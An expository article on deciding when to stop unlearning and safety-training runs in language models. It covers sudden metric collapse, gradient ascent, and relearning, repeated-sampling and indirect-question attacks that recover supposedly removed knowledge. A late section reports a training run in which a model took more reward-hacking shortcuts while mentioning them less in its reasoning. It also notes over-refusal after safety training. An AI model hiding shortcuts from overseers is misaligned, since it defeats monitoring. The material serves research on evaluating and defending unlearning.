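# Deciding when to stop removing a behaviour from an AI model when the effect comes suddenly

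## What happens in a removal run and why stopping it is a decision

Developers train a large language model on far more text than anyone can check, and they may later want to remove some of what it learned. The model may recite a copyrighted novel, hold knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, or answer requests it should refuse. Retraining the model from scratch without the offending material usually costs too much, so developers do a removal run, in which they train the existing model further on examples chosen to remove the unwanted knowledge or behaviour.

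In most removal runs, somebody has to decide when to stop. Each round of training changes the model a little more, including the parts the developer wants to keep. The decision is not routine, because the unwanted behaviour does not always fade steadily. In some runs it barely changes for a long time and then collapses within a few steps, often past the developer's target and with damage to abilities the developer meant to keep.

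### Three kinds of run

Unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the task by splitting the training data in two. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should be removed, the retain set holds the rest, and the finished model should behave as if it had trained on the retain set alone. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), for example, starts from a model trained on the Harry Potter novels and on articles about them from a fan-written encyclopedia. The novels are the forget set and the articles are the retain set, so the model should forget Aunt Petunia's lines but still know which spell opens things.

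Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and changes what the model does when somebody asks for it. The developer mixes ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals, and the model learns to imitate both. The proportions vary widely. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), it is often enough for refusals to make up about 5 per cent of the mix, while *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 4,700 harmless prompts with helpful answers. The harmful prompts act as the forget set and the harmless ones as the retain set.

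Safety fine-tuning targets a disposition that shows up across many subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines models that were trained on code with security holes and then became harmful in conversations unrelated to code. The removal run trained them further on a small number of correct answers, in programming or another field. The forget set is the insecure code, although the run does not use it. The paper's claim is limited to this one type of misbehaviour, and even there the measurements need care, because Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that apparently rapid recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

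### Steps, checkpoints and adapters

All of these runs work the same way. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text that actually follows. For a single token, the loss is close to 0 when the model gives the right token a probability near 1, 0.69 when the probability is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. In a training step, the optimiser takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) affects the loss, and changes all the weights slightly to move the loss in the desired direction. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

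Refusal training and safety fine-tuning lower the loss on answers that the developer wants. Unlearning often does the reverse and raises the loss on the forget set, a procedure called gradient ascent. To protect everything else, developers usually add a second term, and Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the general form as

minimise ℓ_f(θ) + λ · ℓ_r(θ)

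Here θ is the model's weights, ℓ_f is a quantity that falls as the model forgets, and ℓ_r is one that rises as the model gets worse on the retain set. The coefficient λ sets the relative importance of forgetting and retaining, but it doesn't determine how many steps to take.

In their experiments, Fan and colleagues train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, on a forget set of plain text about biosecurity and a retain set of general Wikipedia text. Each run lasts 125 steps, with a batch size of four and a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.00005. A change that takes ten steps would take up less than a tenth of such a run.

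A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in the run. Checkpoints let the developer go back, but a full copy of a large model takes up a lot of space. Many removal runs avoid this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021) as a way to fine-tune with less memory and compute. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r far smaller than d or k. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the largest size that Hu and colleagues mention for GPT-3, and r = 4, B and A together hold about 98,000 numbers, compared with 151 million in the original. B starts at zero, so the run begins from exactly the original model, and subtracting BA restores that model.

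On GPT-3 this cut the size of a checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions and the original they share take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Adapters therefore make it practical to save the model every few steps, but they don't make it easier to find out what each saved copy can do.

### What developers measure, and what it costs

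The target metric measures how much of the unwanted knowledge or behaviour is left. Most target metrics for unlearning come from three public benchmarks.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, so that no model could know the facts before being trained on them. A model trained on all 200 must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of them and still answer questions about the others, real authors and the world in general.

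MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It measures verbatim recall, factual recall and retained ability. It also tests whether an outsider could tell that the model was trained on the forget set, and how well a method works with larger forget sets and repeated requests.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. They serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge without revealing the most dangerous details. A successful run lowers accuracy on these questions towards the 25 per cent expected from guessing, without much reducing scores on general tests.

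These metrics differ in how much computation they need. Measuring the loss on a known text takes a single pass through the model. MUSE tests verbatim recall by giving the model the opening of a passage and scoring how much of its continuation overlaps with the original. This takes more computation because the model has to generate the continuation token by token. Multiple-choice questions are quick to score but ambiguous, because a wrong letter can come from a model that has lost the knowledge or from one that can no longer form a sentence. Fan and colleagues therefore also have the model answer in its own words and use a second model to judge whether the reply contains the correct answer.

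The abilities a model should keep need separate tests, and one test is seldom enough. TOFU orders its tests by distance from the forget set, starting with the remaining invented authors, then real authors, then general facts. Damage often starts in knowledge that overlaps with the deleted material, so a test on distant facts could miss it.

The training itself is fairly quick. Lee and colleagues report between 4 and 9 seconds per step for a model with 7 billion weights on eight graphics processors. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) timed complete runs of existing methods on a single, faster processor. Runs on TOFU took between 5 and 17 minutes, and the slowest on the MUSE news articles took a little over an hour. None of these times includes testing the checkpoints. Di Gennaro and colleagues count that testing, along with storage,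 among the main avoidable overheads of unlearning.

Researchers reduce this work by choosing a checkpoint with a small test and running the full evaluation only on that one. *H2DF* (2026) uses a fixed screen of 200 examples. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026), a study of removing whole narratives from models, bases the choice on 15 responses. Small samples give rough estimates. If the metric is the share of responses that still show the behaviour, and the true share is one half, the standard error is about 13 percentage points for a sample of 15 and about 3.5 for a sample of 200. Using the same examples at every checkpoint makes neighbouring checkpoints easier to compare, because differences between samples no longer affect the comparison, but the estimated share at each checkpoint is still uncertain.

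### The retrained reference

The proper standard for unlearning is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Lee and colleagues require an unlearned model to score about the same as this reference on any measurement. The target metric usually shouldn't go to zero, because a model that never saw a certain news article will still get some questions about it right, by guessing or from other training text.

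TOFU and MUSE can supply the retrained reference because both first teach the material in a short fine-tuning run. The experimenters fine-tune a second copy of the starting model on the retain set alone, which takes little longer than making the first. A developer with a finished commercial model would have to find every document that carries the unwanted information, then repeat the original training on trillions of tokens. WMDP has the same difficulty, because the hazardous knowledge came from the general training data and nobody has a list of the documents that contain it. A developer who had the retrained reference could release it and would not need a removal run.

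The standard for other runs has to come from elsewhere. After a bad fine-tuning, a natural comparison is the model from before it. Refusal training has no such reference point, so the developer has to choose what refusal rate is high enough.

### The stopping problem

Write θ(t) for the weights after t steps, m(t) for the true value of the target metric and u(t) for the true level of retained ability. The developer evaluates the model every k steps, where k is the evaluation interval, and sees only estimates:

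m̂(t) = m(t) + noise, û(t) = u(t) + noise

After each evaluation the developer can continue, stop and keep the current model, or stop and go back to an earlier checkpoint. A stopping rule settles in advance which of these to do, given all the readings so far; many such rules fire when a monitored quantity crosses a threshold. Let s be the step of the model that the developer finally keeps, m* the intended level of the target metric and u* the lowest acceptable level of ability. A simple way to write down what is at stake is

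cost = a · max(0, m(s) − m*) + b · max(0, u* − u(s)) + c · max(0, m* − m(s)) + price of training and testing

The first term measures how much of the unwanted behaviour remains, and the second measures collateral damage, the loss of abilities that the run should have spared. The third measures overshoot, which is how far the target metric has gone past its intended level. The values of a, b and c depend on the case. A developer removing knowledge of pathogens will choose a high value for a, while one removing a novel from a popular assistant may care more about b.

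*Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of ordinary training, distinguishes two ways to choose a checkpoint. In post-hoc selection, the developer trains for a fixed number of epochs and then takes the checkpoint with the best validation score. In early stopping, the developer watches a criterion during the run, halts when the model meets it, and keeps the best checkpoint up to that point. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe post-hoc selection as the usual practice in unlearning. It carries over imperfectly because a removal run has to satisfy two measures, while ordinary training often has only one score to maximise. *ShadowBench* (2026) handles this by discarding any checkpoint that still produces the target word, has broken down into strings of punctuation, or has lost too much of its general ability to predict text.

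Those two filters correspond to the two errors a developer can make. Stopping too early leaves the behaviour in place. The model may then still recite text whose owner has a legal right to have it deleted, or help with an attack that the developer believes it can no longer assist. If somebody notices, the developer can often fix this by continuing the training.

Stopping too late damages other abilities, and Lee and colleagues point out that these can be hard to recover. In refusal training the typical damage is over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes this as a frequent result of safety training. Overshoot can do harm even when every other ability survives. An outsider can test whether a text was in the training data by looking at the model's loss on it,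 since an unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen the text before. If unlearning drives the loss abnormally high, the text stands out as something the developer tried to erase. MUSE calls leaving the loss too low under-unlearning and driving it too high over-unlearning. Either can reveal that the training data included a patient's medical record that the model was supposed to forget.

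The difficulty a sudden effect adds depends on the evaluation interval and the transition width, which is the number of steps the target metric takes to cross most of its range. Suppose the metric starts at 90 per cent, should end at 30, and would fall to 10 if the run continued. The developer evaluates every 50 steps. If the metric falls steadily over 1,000 steps, it drops 4 points between evaluations. That is hardly more than the noise in a 200-example test, so the developer may well stop one evaluation late, but would then overshoot by only about 4 points.

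If the same fall takes 10 steps, the chance that an evaluation lands inside it is 10 in 50, or one in five. Four times out of five, the developer has one checkpoint at 90 per cent and the next at 10, so no rule for choosing among saved checkpoints can return a model at 30. Noise hardly matters any more, since nobody will mistake a drop of 80 points for chance. But the developer gets no warning. The slope of a gradual fall gives a rough idea of when it will reach its target, whereas the line before a sudden fall is flat, and it looks the same whether the collapse is ten steps away or the learning rate is too low for the run ever to work. A developer who decides the learning rate is too low and raises it will make the eventual fall steeper.

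The developer can go back to the last checkpoint before the drop, repeat the 50 steps and evaluate after each one, though this takes 50 evaluations instead of one. The repeat will follow the same path only if the developer restores the optimiser's internal state and the order of the examples as well as the weights. Even then, the finer search finds a good model only if there is one between the two checkpoints, which depends on whether the damage to other abilities comes after the forgetting or along with it.

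## What a sudden collapse of the target metric does and does not show

When the target metric drops from 90 per cent at one checkpoint to 10 at the next, the model may have lost the unwanted behaviour in between, and the developer would then need to measure more often. The model may instead have been changing steadily since the start of the run, while the metric responded only near the end. In that case, a better metric would have shown the change earlier. The model may also still have most of the behaviour in a form that the metric doesn't detect, in which case a developer who stops there has stopped too early.

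### How sudden is sudden

Whether a change counts as abrupt depends on how often the model is evaluated. Let w be the transition width, measured here as the number of steps the metric takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its total fall, and let k be the evaluation interval, as before. The ratio w/k is then roughly the number of evaluations during the transition. A change is abrupt if w/k is below 1, because at most one evaluation can then take place during the transition, and often none does.

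Abruptness in this sense depends partly on how often the developer evaluates the model. If the metric falls over 10 steps and the developer evaluates every 50, the ratio of the fall's width to the evaluation interval is 0.2. If the developer evaluates every 2 steps, the ratio is 5, and the same fall is steep rather than abrupt, because the developer gets about five readings on the way down and can stop at one of them. This measure is useful because the developer wants to know whether it is possible to stop partway through the fall. However, saved checkpoints give only an upper limit on the fall's width. If two checkpoints 50 steps apart give readings of 90 and 10 per cent, the fall could have taken 45 steps or just one.

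A true discontinuity would be a jump with no values in between. Training changes the weights in steps, so the run itself cannot show what happens within a step. But a developer can build models between two neighbouring checkpoints by averaging their weights, (1 − α)θ(t) + αθ(t+1), and varying α from 0 to 1. The probability that a language model assigns to a text varies continuously with the weights, so along this line it passes through every value between those at the two checkpoints. Only the metric can add a discontinuity, by turning probabilities into a yes or a no. Greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next token, does this. If the right token has a single competitor and its probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, it disappears from the output.

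Researchers also need a way to date a break. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of how a language model acquires grammar, take the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

which is the change in the metric f over the next Δ steps minus the change over the previous Δ. For a falling metric one would look for the minimum. The formula returns some step for any curve, including a gentle one, so it locates a break without establishing that there is one. It also depends on having checkpoints close enough together. Chen and colleagues found the break clearly in their own runs, but in a public set of comparable runs the checkpoints were too far apart to show its timing. The loss drop that they studied was at least 10,000 steps wide. That is brief in a run planned for a million steps, but the 125-step removal runs of Fan and colleagues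 would fit into it 80 times.

### Metrics that manufacture jumps

A developer removing a novel from a model's memory might count how often the model reproduces a 20-token passage word for word. The probability of reproducing the passage is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If every token has probability p, the product is p²⁰.

| Probability of each token | Log-probability of the passage | Probability of exact reproduction |
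|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | −2.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | −4.5 | 0.01 |

When p is 0.9, the model still gives the right token nine tenths of its probability at each step, but exact reproduction has dropped by 70 percentage points. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, 20 · ln p, which falls by 1.9 from the top row to the middle one and by 2.4 from the middle row to the bottom. The drop in exact reproduction is sharper for longer passages. With 20 tokens, it falls from 90 to 10 per cent as p falls from 0.995 to 0.89. With 200 tokens, p only has to fall from 0.9995 to 0.989 for the same drop.

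The collapse also comes early. Suppose training lowers the log-odds of each token, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.1 per step from a starting value of 8, where the model is almost certain of every token. Exact reproduction stays above 90 per cent for 27 steps and drops below 10 per cent at step 59, even though the log-odds fall at the same rate throughout. At step 59 the model still gives each correct token a probability of 0.89, which doesn't fall to 10 per cent until step 102.

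Continuous metrics can also exaggerate a change. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a large rise in loss can increase perplexity by many orders of magnitude. In one of the gradient-ascent runs in *ShadowBench*, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, perplexity on the forget set was 2.5 before the run, 6.2 after the first epoch, 48 billion after the second and 4.5 billion billion after the third. The corresponding losses are 0.9, 1.8, 24.6 and 42.9. The loss still jumps in the second epoch, but it rises almost as much in the third. Because the experimenters saved only one checkpoint per epoch, these figures don't show whether the jump took the whole epoch or a few steps.

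One metric can collapse while another barely moves. *ShadowBench* also reports a run on another open model, Qwen3-8B, with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a modified form of gradient ascent. After one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00001, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones had fallen from 0.31 to 0.10 on the forget set, but perplexity on the same correct answers had risen only from 2.5 to 2.8. Overlap on the retain set had fallen by about the same proportion, from 0.27 to 0.09. The run seems to have changed how the model answers questions in general, with little effect on what it knew about the target. A developer tracking only the overlap on the forget set could have concluded that two thirds of the knowledge was gone.

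This reasoning is best known from work on abilities that seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from the metric. In Chen and colleagues' summary, apparent breakthroughs often become linear when researchers replace an all-or-nothing score such as accuracy with a continuous one. BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, has a related example. Only the largest models could find a checkmate in one move, which looked like a sudden ability, but the rate at which models proposed legal moves had risen steadily with model size.

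The argument has limits, because a new metric doesn't change what the developer has to prevent. If the forget set contains a password, a model that gets most of the characters right but never the whole string has become much less dangerous, and the collapse of exact reproduction is what matters. A continuous metric gives the developer a second curve that may move sooner. In the example with the falling log-odds, the loss on the passage rises about fifteenfold during the 27 steps in which exact reproduction stays above 90 per cent.

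The argument also shows only that a metric can produce a jump, not that it produced a particular one. Developers can test whether it did by replotting the same curve on other axes.

### Replotting the collapse

Chen and colleagues ran this test on BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained it three times from different random starting points. In each run, at about the same stage, some of its attention heads (the components that determine which other words the model draws on) began to focus on grammatically related words. Soon afterwards, the model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

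Both changes were abrupt on all-or-nothing scores. An attention head scored a point if it gave its largest weight to the right word, and the model scored a point if it gave the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the attention score with the weight on the right word and the grammar score with p/(p + p̄), where p is a probability the model gives the grammatical sentence and p̄ is the one it gives the ungrammatical sentence.

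They then changed the horizontal axis. A training step is not a fixed amount of change, and if something makes the optimiser take longer steps for a while, a gradual change in the model will look sudden. The learning rate was an unlikely culprit, since it had been falling smoothly since step 10,000, well before the transition. But other factors can affect the size of a step, so Chen and colleagues plotted the scores against three measures of how far the weights had moved:

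- the size of the weights, ‖θ(t)‖
- their distance from the starting point, ‖θ(t) − θ(0)‖
- the length of the path they had travelled, the sum of ‖θ(i) − θ(i−1)‖ over all steps so far

The transition still occurred under all of these changes. Chen and colleagues had to approximate the path length with straight lines between saved checkpoints, which underestimates the length of a winding path.

Their strongest evidence is that when they penalized attention to grammatically related words throughout training, the model never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities. A quirk of the grammar score wouldn't respond this way to a change inside the model.

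These results come from a model acquiring an ability over many thousands of steps, so they don't show that collapses in removal runs are equally real. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that such transitions might disappear with a different architecture or better optimiser settings. The method still applies to removal runs, and measuring the loss on the forget set takes little compute. With LoRA, the distance from the starting point is the size of the product BA, added up over the adapted layers.

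If the collapse looks more gradual when plotted against how far the weights have moved, the weights were moving unusually fast at that point, and limiting the size of each update should slow the fall. If it still looks sharp, a small change in the weights is enough to change the behaviour, and the developer needs smaller steps and more evaluations across that stretch.

### Training the knowledge back in

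Even if a collapse passes both checks, the model may still have the behaviour, because the replots only test whether the model changed as suddenly as the metric did.

One way to find out is relearning, which means briefly retraining the unlearned model to see how much comes back. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, did this with two open models, Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using no more relearning data than the forget set contained. In one experiment, Yi-6B began with 78.9 per cent accuracy on the scientific abstracts and computer code it had to forget. Gradient ascent, with a second term that kept the model near its original behaviour on the retain set, lowered this to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on the learning rate. Retraining with a single pass over the forget set brought it back to about 77 per cent.

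Those drops are modest, and Xu and colleagues got larger ones by processing a series of up to 100 removal requests. In some runs, accuracy collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set, and relearning restored both. In others, relearning failed and the damage appeared permanent. Accuracy after unlearning didn't distinguish the two outcomes. Xu and colleagues attribute this to where the weights change, because small changes near the model's output can ruin its scores while leaving its internal representations largely intact.

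They also tried to recover the knowledge without proper retraining, using adversarial prompts, coarser rounding of the weights, and prompts containing five examples from the forget set, but none of these worked on the models that had collapsed reversibly. A developer who tested such a model only with prompts would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

One objection to relearning tests is that training a model on the forget set teaches it that material. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that even training on other material can do so. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU, ten for each author. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly,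 although these were about different invented authors. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess, so relearning on such a benchmark can appear to restore knowledge that the model never had.

Some recoveries are too large and too fast for this explanation. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model trained to unlearn biosecurity knowledge. After unlearning, the model answered 29.9 per cent of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly. After further training on five examples from the retain set, it answered 62.4 per cent correctly, close to the original model's 64.4 per cent. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge had probably survived.

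Even here, the result depends on the answer format. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored the original accuracy when they scored models by their most probable answer letter, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. An attack that searches for a 100-token string to put before each question raised accuracy to 53.9 per cent when the model chose a letter, but only to 26.3 per cent when it wrote its own answer.

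Feng and colleagues suspect that such a string can carry answers into the model. They calculate that 100 tokens can encode about 1,500 bits, and that storing the right answers to 55 per cent of the questions would take about 1,430. This capacity is weak evidence by itself, because the search uses fewer than ten of the questions and has no direct access to the other answers. But they also ran the search on a copy of a small model that they had deliberately overfitted to the test, and the resulting string raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. Information about the test had therefore passed through the string, at least under conditions designed to make this easy.

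A fair relearning test needs a control, so the experimenter can give the unlearned model and the retrained reference the same extra training and compare how quickly they improve. If the unlearned model improves much faster, it had something left to recover. This comparison is feasible only where a retrained reference exists, as on TOFU and MUSE.

### Asking more than once

Recovering knowledge doesn't always require training. Most benchmarks use greedy decoding and so see one answer per question, while deployed models usually draw each token at random according to its probability. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what happens when somebody asks the same question k times. If S₁, …, S_k are the scores of the k answers, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete one, then

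leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. It is estimated from n = 200 answers per question. If the scores are all 0 or 1 and c of the answers leak, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is less noisy than drawing k answers and taking the most revealing one, because it uses all 200.

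Reisizadeh and colleagues noticed that unlearning may suppress only the beginning of a sensitive answer. Once the model happens to produce the first sensitive token, it assigns high probability to those that follow. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of the first token in the 20-token passage to 0.02 and leaves the other nineteen at 0.99. The model then never reproduces the passage under greedy decoding, but it does so in 1.7 per cent of sampled attempts. In 128 such attempts, the chance of at least one exact copy is 88 per cent.

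Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a model with about a billion weights on TOFU, sampling its answers at full randomness. They used a second model to judge whether each answer implied the correct one. RULE is their own method, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO.

| Model | Leak with 1 answer | Leak with 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
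| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods provide only an illusion of forgetting, but the leak is smaller when compared with the retrained reference. That model never saw the forgotten authors, yet it still produces a correct answer to most questions within 128 attempts, presumably because many of the facts are guessable. The leak that remains after NPO is therefore the difference from the reference, which is 0.04 with one answer and 0.12 with 128. This leak is real and grows with the number of attempts, but it is much smaller than 0.745.

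BLUR-NPO leaks less than the reference in both columns, and RULE leaks far less. If the aim is a model that behaves as though it had never seen the data, RULE's leak of 0.041 is too low. A developer who wants to keep dangerous knowledge away from users may still prefer RULE.

How much the model leaks depends strongly on how it samples. When Reisizadeh and colleagues allowed only the most probable tokens, leakage on TOFU barely changed as they asked for more answers. In their tests, this restriction mattered more than the sampling temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens. A developer therefore has to test with the settings users will have, or with looser ones if users can change them.

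A metric can also stay low under repeated sampling because the model has lost the ability to answer the questions at all. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, a model unlearned with NPO really did fall to chance level, scoring 26 per cent however many answers Reisizadeh and colleagues drew. But when they added a fifth option for saying it didn't know, the model chose that option more than 90 per cent of the time. When they asked for free-form answers, it wrote gibberish.

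### Asking without the name

*ShadowBench* tests whether a model has forgotten a person or only the connection to that person's name. In its main experiment, the forget set is 300 questions and answers about Elon Musk, all of which include his name. Each test question describes someone without naming them, for instance as the founder of a tunnelling company, and the model must pick which of four further facts is about the same person. The test includes only questions that the original model answered correctly by working out who was meant, so accuracy before unlearning is 100 per cent.

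The unlearned models had all passed the selection rule described earlier, so they no longer produced Musk's name when asked directly. NPO seemed to have worked on Qwen3-8B according to the direct measures. The overlap with correct answers had fallen from 0.31 to 0.11, and perplexity on the forget set had risen from 2.5 to about 2,500. But the model still answered 64.9 per cent of the indirect questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and in 92.2 per cent of cases Musk's name appeared in the reasoning it wrote before answering.

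The model relied partly on mentioning the name. On 50 questions that it had answered correctly, the experimenters told it not to mention the name while reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 100 to 63 per cent. When they applied the same unlearning method to little-known people, the forbidden name never appeared in the reasoning, so a developer who searched the model's output for it would have found nothing. Accuracy on the indirect questions was still between 60 and 90 per cent.

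The comparison with other people is stronger evidence against the unlearning methods than the headline figure. On indirect questions about people the model was meant to remember, its accuracy also fell, from 100 to 75.8 per cent. The run therefore reduced its knowledge of Musk by only 11 points more than its knowledge of those people. There is no retrained reference model, so nobody knows what a model that had never heard of Musk would score. It might score above 25 per cent by ruling out facts that belong to people it does know.

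*ShadowBench* also tracks these measures from epoch to epoch. The overlap on direct questions collapses within the first epoch, but the model still names the target in its reasoning close to 100 per cent of the time until its general abilities break down.

### Training on the visible reasoning

What a model writes about its behaviour can similarly differ from what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process could see the model's written reasoning and put pressure on it. Some of the model's solutions took shortcuts that earned a high score without doing the task properly.

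During training, words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions are roughly proportional to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46.

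Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model stop discussing them in the first run. That first run wasn't strictly a removal run, and nothing in the figures indicates a sudden change. But a developer who had used talk of shortcuts as the target metric would have recorded a large success while the shortcuts themselves became more common and harder to detect.

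### A stopping rule that fires too early

A stopping rule is based on the target metric m(t). The harm after release depends on b(t), the amount of the behaviour that people can still bring out by asking repeatedly, asking indirectly or training the model further. If m collapses before b, the rule ends the removal process while b is still high. The developer may even record an overshoot because m has gone past its intended level, though people can still bring out much of the behaviour.

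A sudden collapse makes this mistake more tempting than a gradual decline does, because it looks like the moment when the knowledge left the model. The developer can guard against this by running further tests when the collapse occurs instead of ending the run. Useful tests at that checkpoint include drawing many answers to each question, rephrasing the questions without names, and checking whether scores on the retain set fell at the same time. These tests take too much compute to run every few steps, but the developer needs them only at a handful of checkpoints.

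If the tests show that the behaviour is still there, more of the same training may not help. In *ShadowBench*, the hidden knowledge of Musk disappeared only when the model was breaking down, so no later checkpoint of those runs was a good place to stop. The developer then has to change what the run trains on. RULE does this by sampling many answers in every epoch and adding the most revealing ones to the forget set, so that the next epoch trains on what the previous one missed.

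## Why removal by gradient ascent runs away

Gradient ascent can collapse a model for real, because its loss has no lowest value at which training could settle. For a prompt x and a text y from the forget set, it minimises

L_GA(θ) = average of log π_θ(y|x)

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to y after x. This is the ordinary training loss with the sign reversed. The ordinary loss can't go below zero, because a probability can't exceed 1. L_GA starts close to zero for a memorised text and can fall without limit as the probability shrinks.

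### A push that does not fade

Zhang and colleagues explain the consequence with a simple softmax classifier. It computes a score z_j = θ_j · x for each class j and turns the scores into probabilities p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k). If l is the right class, then

log p_l = z_l − log Σ exp(z_k)

and the gradient with respect to θ_l is

(1 − p_l) x

Each step of gradient ascent subtracts η(1 − p_l)x from θ_l, where η is the learning rate, so the score z_l falls by η(1 − p_l)‖x‖². Ordinary training adds the same term instead, so it slows down as p_l approaches 1. Gradient ascent drives p_l towards 0, so the factor 1 − p_l rises towards 1 and stays close to it. As a result, an example that the model has already forgotten keeps producing the largest updates at every later step.

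The formula also produces a sudden fall when training is regular. Suppose there are two classes, and the log-odds of the correct one fall by 0.1 × (1 − p) per step, where p is its probability. Starting from a probability of 0.99, the model takes about 920 steps to reach 0.9 and only about 130 more to reach 0.1. After another 130 steps, the probability is below one in a million. A developer who would accept any probability between 0.3 and 0.1 has about 17 steps in which to stop, after more than 1,000 steps to reach that range.

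The flat stretch is usually shorter in real runs because most use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. This enlarges the tiny early steps.

Gradient ascent also raises the score of each wrong class j by ηp_j‖x‖², so the most probable wrong answer gains the most and extends its lead. Similarly, *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that training can raise a language model's loss either by lowering the score of the right token or by raising the scores of others. This may be why models often end up repeating a few words after gradient ascent.

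The damage spreads because the model uses the same weights for every example. For another input x′, the same step changes the score of class l by −η(1 − p_l)(x · x′). Each step therefore also lowers that score for retained examples that resemble the forget set, and this continues after the model has forgotten.

### The collapse on TOFU

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs, or about 60 steps, to make it forget 5 per cent of the invented authors in TOFU. They measured forgetting by testing whether the unlearned model and the retrained reference model differed in how strongly they preferred true answers to false ones. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as success because it meant the test had found no significant difference between the two models.

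The p-value rose briefly, then dropped to almost zero. General ability fell to zero and the answers turned into gibberish. Even at its peak the p-value stayed below 0.05, so none of the evaluated checkpoints would have passed. The evaluations in this run came only once per epoch, about every six steps, and could have missed a better model in between. When the task was to forget just 1 per cent of the authors, evaluations after every step showed the peak at step six.

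Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, tracked the damage on the 5 per cent task, again over about 60 steps. At each step they took the dot product of the gradient of the loss on a set of texts and the gradient of the unlearning objective. A negative result means the step makes the model worse at those texts. Before about step 20, the effect on the forget set could be larger than the effect on everything else. Between steps 20 and 40, both values fell sharply to around −350,000, and the harm to other texts was at least as large as the forgetting. The values then returned towards zero, but by then the model had lost its abilities.

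Wang and colleagues attribute the runaway to a factor of 1/p, which they call inverse confidence. The gradient of log p is 1/p times the gradient of p, and in their run 1/p passed 10¹⁷ at around step 30. The effect on the update is much smaller than this suggests, because the gradient of p contains a factor of p that cancels most of the 1/p. In the softmax classifier, this leaves the 1 − p from before. Their explanation still holds in a weaker form, since training keeps acting on tokens that the model has already unlearned.

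The window for stopping is narrow because the model passes through the right amount of forgetting when the gradient is near full strength. Damage to other abilities narrows it further. Newer experiments are consistent with this. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient ascent destroys a model's general usefulness within tens of steps.

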